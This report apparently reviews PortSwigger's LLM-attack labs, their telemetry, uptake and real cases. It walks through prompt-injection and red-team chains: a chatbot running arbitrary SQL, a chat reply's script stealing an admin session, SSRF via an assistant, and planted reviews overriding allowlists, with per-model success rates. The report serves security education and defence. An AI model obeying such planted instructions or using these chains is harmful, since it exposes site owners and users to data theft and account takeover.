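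CAI was already labelling tool output as data when the agent followed the planted instructions. The researchers suggest that the label made the content look more trustworthy, but they don't report a comparison with and without it. They also call the original agents "unprotected", but write that every variant got past guardrails active at the time, so the 91.4% is best read as the rate before the new defences.

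Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning trace the problem to attention, the calculation a model uses to weigh pieces of text against one another. The formula has no term for whether text comes from a trusted source. This helps explain why a label can't guarantee safety. Attacks won't necessarily succeed most of the time, though, and the scanner in the June account rejected several injections.

The study strongly supports the labs' basic assumption but provides less evidence about how often such an attack would work on another scanner. It covers one framework in 2025, and Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, which develops that framework. The attacker in the study also controlled the whole server, whereas the attacker in the labs controls only a comment on someone else's site.

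### PortSwigger's own AI tools

PortSwigger has a commercial interest in this subject. It announced Burp AI, a set of AI features for Burp Suite, in March 2025, before the scanner topic appeared. According to PortSwigger's *Burp AI capabilities* page, these features can explain unfamiliar code, investigate possible flaws and reduce false alarms. On 27 July 2026, *Introducing Burp AT* (Hutchings, 2026) announced the public beta of an AI agent that plans and carries out testing tasks.

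Hutchings argues that a professional test needs boundaries the model can't bypass. The labs teach much the same lesson, so they also help make the case for PortSwigger's product. PortSwigger's guide to the agent, *Burp AT*, says that Burp's own software enforces the agent's permissions, so the limits don't depend on instructions that an AI could ignore. PortSwigger's *Prompting Burp AT effectively* tells testers to treat pages and responses as untrusted and not to use limits written in a prompt as security controls.

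PortSwigger's *AI trust and data handling* describes exceptions to those boundaries. In Burp Suite Professional, custom scripts can send requests outside the permitted targets, although a user must approve each script first and can disable scripting altogether. In the enterprise version, autonomous tests can use most tools without approval for each action, and some scripts supplied by PortSwigger can bypass the checks on targets.

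A separate feature, AI-enhanced scanning, blocks destructive request methods such as DELETE and PUT, as well as database operations that could lose data. Blocking those two methods wouldn't have prevented the deletion of Carlos's account in the first scanner lab. According to the June account, the site handles that deletion through POST, the method that ordinary web forms use. A request's method alone doesn't show whether it is safe, so a scanner must also determine what the request will do.

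### What the labs record

Unlike the original chat labs, the scanner labs carry a notice that they collect telemetry (records of how people use them). PortSwigger's *Academy Lab Telemetry Privacy Notice* lists user and session identifiers, start and completion times, learners' actions, and the full text of comments and reviews. It also lists the model used, messages to and from it, its tool calls and their results, and the scanner's findings. PortSwigger may shorten some of these fields.

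PortSwigger's stated purposes for using learners' data include running the labs, investigating misuse, improving products, and developing and improving AI-powered features. Its legal basis is "legitimate interests" under UK data protection law, rather than the learner's consent. PortSwigger promises to mark these labs clearly before learners enter them, so anyone who objects can stay out. Learners can also ask to see or delete their personal data, or object to its use.

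PortSwigger says it removes or masks personal data where feasible before analysis, regularly reviews which fields it needs, and doesn't share personal data for marketing. It may share telemetry with companies that provide hosting, analytics and infrastructure, under data processing agreements. It promises to keep the data no longer than necessary but gives no fixed retention period. It also asks learners to keep personal data out of free-text fields, so it makes sense to use an invented name when posting a comment.

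The notice doesn't identify the AI features that the records may help to improve. PortSwigger's separate terms for its commercial AI tools let it use anonymised data to improve those tools, but its contracts bar its AI providers from storing customers' data or training models on it. The lab notice doesn't include a similar promise about training by outside AI providers.

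## Who uses the course, and how its lessons compare with real cases

PortSwigger probably knows how many people have finished the labs, because learners' accounts track their progress, but no such figures appear to be public. The available evidence of use comes from people who have written about the labs, taught with them or recommended them.

### Learners' write-ups

Learners published write-ups of the chat labs in English and Chinese from 2024 to 2026, so the labs were still attracting people about two years after they appeared. Some learners understood the attacks well enough to explain them. The write-ups can't show how many others tried the labs, since people who give up seldom publish anything.

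The training site PentesterLab does publish completion counts. In mid-November 2026, its *AI Security* badge page showed that 161 students had completed the first exercise, 60 the fifth and 32 the last of the seven then available. Similar counts for PortSwigger would show where learners tend to give up.

Learners describe the main lesson differently. yashfren stresses that an attacker can get in by tricking the model into acting for them. Another walkthrough, *PortSwigger: Web LLM attacks*, stresses that an attacker who controls the model can reach whatever the model can reach. The second lesson is more useful to a developer because it raises the question of which permissions the model should have. Neither account shows that its writer could find the same flaw on an unfamiliar site without a stated goal or a solution to consult.

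### Teaching

A course that links to the Academy may use any of its topics, but two recent examples clearly use the LLM material. *LLM vulnerabilities* (Boberic Kraticev, 2026), a set of slides from January 2026 by a lecturer at the University of Novi Sad in Serbia, sends students directly to the excessive agency lab. They first play Gandalf, a game in which the player talks a chatbot into revealing a password. After the lab, they test models on their own computers and run Garak, a tool that sends attack prompts automatically.

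The slides also include five numbered assignments, all about what a model writes, such as a password, a forbidden answer or a stereotype. The PortSwigger lab is the only exercise in the class where the model changes something on a website. The slides don't record how many students took the class or solved the lab.

The second example is a Taiwanese study plan from September 2026, *LLM 應用資安怎麼學* (Eric, 2026), which divides the subject into four stages: mapping the threats, practising attacks, studying systems that retrieve documents or use tools, and testing defences. PortSwigger's LLM topic belongs mainly to the second stage, and Eric also lists PortSwigger as a resource for the third. Readers who don't know XSS or SSRF should start with the Academy's ordinary web topics.

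Eric tells learners to record two results separately: whether the model produced what the attacker wanted, and whether the application then did something it shouldn't have. This matters in Lab 2, where the assistant can report an error after the server has already deleted the file.

Eric also starts from a 2026 edition of the OWASP list, and on 25 August rechecked the link it gives to OWASP's site. AI Security Consortium matches 23 of its labs to the same edition. Together these are good evidence that the edition exists, although OWASP's site menu didn't list it in October.

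### Bug bounty hunters

*LLM Hacking PT 2!*, an undated issue of Jason Haddix's newsletter Executive Offense, recommends the four chat labs. Haddix, a well-known security trainer, likes them because they are partly hidden inside a real application and represent some of the most common flaws in web applications that use LLMs. The claim about common flaws is Haddix's professional judgement rather than a count, but Haddix sells a competing class and has no obvious reason to flatter PortSwigger.

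A later issue, Executive Offense's *Free AI Security Labs Update!*, announces that Haddix's directory of free labs has grown from 23 to 71. Its suggested order of study starts beginners on Gandalf and similar games, then moves on to a set of prompt injection lessons and a group of labs about agents. It doesn't name PortSwigger, whose labs may well still be in the directory but now have many more competitors.

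Martin Voelk, a consultant and bug bounty hunter, uses the labs in paid courses. In Udemy's *Ethical hacking against and with AI/LLM/ML training course*, Voelk solves all of PortSwigger's LLM labs on video. Voelk no longer maintains that course but offers the same walkthroughs in *The Ultimate AI/LLM/ML Penetration Testing Course*. The course page credits Voelk with thousands of serious findings in bounty programmes but doesn't connect any of them to the labs.

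No paid bug report whose author credits the labs has turned up, nor has a recommendation from the large bounty platforms HackerOne, Bugcrowd or Intigriti. This is only weak evidence that the labs haven't helped anyone, because hunters rarely list their training in a report and many reports stay private.

The market for these skills has grown. Valid reports of AI flaws rose by 210% in a year and reports of prompt injection by 540%, according to HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report 2025*. These increases may have started from a very small base, and they aren't evidence that PortSwigger's free course contributed. Possible causes include more AI products to test and the AI tools that nearly 70% of researchers use, according to HackerOne's *3 Signals You Can’t Ignore from the 2025 Hacker-Powered Security Report*.

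Total payouts have risen much more slowly. SC Media's *HackerOne bug bounties increase* puts them at $81 million over 12 months, 13% more than the year before. The next annual report, HackerOne (2026), gives $89.1 million in payouts and 92,194 valid vulnerability reports. If those two totals cover the same reports, the average payout is about $970 per report, across all kinds of flaws. The best-known prizes are far larger. Pogorelec (2026) reported in November, in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, that OpenAI now pays up to $172,000 for exceptional critical findings. For a learner deciding whether the labs will pay off, the average is a better guide than the top prizes.

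### A chatbot that ran a stranger's queries

One rewarded finding closely resembles lab 1. *Dumping a Database with an AI Chatbot* (Pandya, 2024) describes work for the Synack Red Team, outside testers whom the security company Synack pays for valid findings. On one server's login page, Pandya typed "admin" as the username and got in, then discovered that any random string also worked.

Pandya found a chatbot behind the login and, not yet thinking about security, asked what it could do. It replied that it could query employee data and run SQL. When Pandya asked how many departments the organisation had, it ran a query and answered 73. Pandya then typed a complete SQL query, and the chatbot ran that too.

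Further queries listed the database's tables and showed that the chatbot was connected as "postgres", the usual name of the administrator account in the PostgreSQL database system. Pandya copied ten rows from a table of people as proof, reported the flaw and received a reward. Pandya found only afterwards that the chatbot could also list and read files on the server.

The file access probably came from that administrator account, because PostgreSQL doesn't normally give it to ordinary accounts. A restricted account would have limited the damage to the tables it could read. A stranger could still have read those tables, so the organisation also needed a working login and narrower functions.

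A tester following PortSwigger's method would have found the same flaw, but Pandya doesn't mention the course and calls this their first LLM-related finding. The case is good evidence that lab 1 is realistic. It also suggests that a competent web tester may not need a lab to find such an exposed flaw.

### From a chat reply to an administrator's account

The second case took more steps. Quarkslab broke into a customer's live system during a red-team exercise, a realistic attack that the customer had commissioned on itself. To protect the customer, Quarkslab published a reconstruction built around an invented medical assistant. The reconstruction uses a different model because the original was no longer available. The chain of flaws is real, but the prompts and replies in the account are illustrations.

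The testers started with a low-privileged account. The application didn't limit how many messages they could send, so they used the tool Spikee to submit a large set of attack prompts and looked through the replies for odd behaviour. They found that the chat window displayed images from any address the model wrote. As in the Superhuman case, an attacker could use an image address to send out private data, here a summary of a patient's records.

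The testers kept looking for a more serious flaw and found that the browser would run a script placed in a frame inside a reply. At first this affected only their own conversation, but two ordinary web flaws let them reach other people.

The first flaw was an unprotected session cookie. The site hadn't set the HttpOnly flag, which stops scripts from reading a cookie, so the script could copy the token that proved who was logged in. The second was a missing ownership check, a flaw known as an insecure direct object reference (IDOR). Each conversation had a predictable address, and any logged-in user could open it. Attackers usually exploit an IDOR to read other people's data, but here it also let a victim open the attacker's conversation.

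The attacker only had to send an administrator the link. Once the administrator opened it, the script sent the token to the attacker, who could use it to log in as the administrator and take over the platform.

| Step in the real case | Nearest chat lab | What the labs leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Pandya logs in with any username | None | Broken login |
| Pandya asks what the chatbot can do | Labs 1 and 2 | Nothing important |
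| The chatbot runs any SQL query | Lab 1 | Reading server files through the database |
| Quarkslab sends prompts in bulk | None | Limits on use |
| A reply loads an outside image | None | Data leaving in an image address |
| A reply runs a script | Lab 4 | Nothing important |
| The script reads the session cookie | None (lab 4's script can't) | Cookie protection |
| A victim opens the attacker's conversation | Labs 3 and 4, through a review | Ownership checks |

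Most of the missing pieces are standard web security, which a tester can study elsewhere in the Academy. The chat labs don't offer practice in combining them with an LLM flaw, but that combination was decisive in Quarkslab's case.

Protecting the cookie would have only partly fixed the problem, because a script in the administrator's browser could still have acted inside the session, as the script in lab 4 does. Quarkslab's main recommendation was to treat every reply from the model as untrusted and to validate and encode it. PortSwigger's defence section omits this rule. Quarkslab also recommended ownership checks and a strict Content Security Policy, which lists what a page may load and run.

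### Classic flaws reached through a model

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, an August paper, make a more general version of the course's argument. They conclude that the LLM usually doesn't create the flaw. It carries an attacker's influence to an ordinary component that trusts what the model wrote. They describe eight kinds of attack, five of which come from earlier research or public reports:

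- SQL injection: researchers showed that a chatbot could turn a plain request for the contents of a table into a working database query.
- Cross-site scripting: Johann Rehberger got DeepSeek's chat to decode a hidden script, which the page then ran and which could read the user's login token.
- Template injection: an application passed the model's reply to a template engine, a program that fills in pages and runs any expressions it finds in them.
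- Command injection: Snyk Labs found a flaw in a server that used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools and data. Planted text in a project file could make a coding assistant add an attacker's command to an ordinary request.
- Missing ownership check: a shop's chatbot gave out other customers' email and delivery addresses to anyone who supplied an order number, and the numbers followed a simple pattern.

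DeepSeek and the shop's chatbot were live services, so they are stronger evidence of real danger than the SQL case, which is a research demonstration. Labs 1, 2 and 4 closely resemble cases on the list, but no chat lab covers template injection or a missing ownership check. The order-number flaw would fit easily into PortSwigger's fictional shop and takes very little skill to exploit.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian constructed the other three attacks by analogy. In the CSRF attack, a malicious page makes a victim's browser save a false fact in an AI assistant's memory, such as the attacker's payment address, and the assistant repeats it days later. In another, the model writes an XML document that makes a poorly secured program open a private file. The third, SSRF, is the only one they tested.

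For that test, they built a concert-ticket site whose assistant could fetch any web address. An administrative service on the same machine accepted requests only from that machine, so an outsider could reach it only through the assistant. In April 2026, they tried four direct attacks ten times each on seven models. The attacks succeeded against Llama 3.3 in all 40 attempts, DeepSeek R1 in 37, Qwen3 Coder in 36, Gemini 3 Pro Preview in 17 and GPT-oss in 13. No attempt succeeded against GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6.

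GPT-oss, in the middle of that range, never disclosed the user records but carried out a deletion in all ten attempts. A model that refuses a milder request may still comply with a more harmful one, so a tester has to try each function separately.

The numbers have some weaknesses. The ten attempts took place in a single conversation, so an early refusal could influence later ones. In every attack but one, an attempt counted as a success only if the assistant also reported the result to the user, so a model that sent the request without reporting the result would have counted as safe.

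The researchers then added a list of permitted addresses to the model's instructions, which stopped all the direct attacks. They also planted a review stating that the list now included the administrative address. Llama followed it all ten times, but the other six models never did. Before the researchers added the list, Llama had followed a planted review only six times, so they infer that the defence made this attack more effective. But they had also changed the review to get round the list, so the new wording may explain the increase.

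They prefer to put the defence in the application's own code, so that the model may name an event but the application decides which address to contact. They also point out that prepared statements, a standard protection against SQL injection, don't help when the model writes the entire query, as it did for Pandya. That case needs a read-only database account, a list of permitted tables and a check that rejects destructive commands.

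### Other training

PortSwigger's course is older than MCP, and its chat and scanner labs don't cover MCP, agents' long-term memory or document retrieval. Newer courses are advertised as covering all three.

| Training | Labs or exercises | Attack or defence | Document retrieval | Agent memory | MCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortSwigger | 8 | Attack, with written advice on defence | No | No | No |
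| AI Goat | 46 | Attack, then a repeat with defences on | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| PentesterLab | 7 available, 51 "coming soon" | Attack | Coming soon | Coming soon | Coming soon |
| Hack The Box | A path of 230 sections | Both | Not listed | Not listed | Yes |

Only seven of the 58 exercises PentesterLab advertises were available in mid-November. All seven were about getting a model to reveal something it should keep secret, and none involved getting it to use a website's functions, so PortSwigger still offered more practice on that subject.

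AI Goat is the course's strongest competitor on scope. It is open source and runs on the learner's own computer or in Google Colab, a service for running code in a browser. Like lab 3, its final exercise begins with a poisoned product review. The learner then replays the attack against three versions of the shop, two of which have defences. AI Security Consortium built these defences from 19 controls, so the learner can see a control fail as well as an attack succeed.

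Hack The Box goes deeper into machine learning. Its module *LLM Output Attacks*, by vautia, covers much of the same ground as PortSwigger's chat labs and adds SQL injection and false information from models. The module is part of a longer path, created with Google, that also teaches attacks on training data and ways to defend models. The path costs 970 cubes, the site's currency, and gives 210 back. Another large site, TryHackMe, has a module called *Attacking LLMs*.

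An experienced tester could fairly call PortSwigger's labs few and simple. Haddix reports that most production systems professionals assess involve agents or several models, which add both obstacles and places to attack. The labs also end once the attack has worked. In *Red-Team Your Own LLM API* (2026), a course exercise lasting four to five hours, students build a weak service, break it, repair it and write automated tests to make sure the flaws don't return. A developer would learn more from that exercise than from another lab where the task is to delete the user Carlos.

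But that exercise also requires the student to write and run a web service. PortSwigger's labs are free, open in a browser and use techniques that web testers already know, so a tester can find out in an evening whether the subject is worth pursuing. Boberic Kraticev and Eric use the labs roughly as a first course to be followed by others, which suits them better than being a student's only course.

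Completing the labs is weak evidence of a person's skill, because the official solutions are public and Voelk's students can copy each step from a video. AI makes this problem worse. Boberic Kraticev already forbids students to ask another LLM for prompts that beat Gandalf. An AI agent that can browse a site and send requests could plausibly complete a lab by itself, especially if it has the solution to follow. An employer would learn more by giving a candidate a small, unfamiliar application and asking which control had failed.
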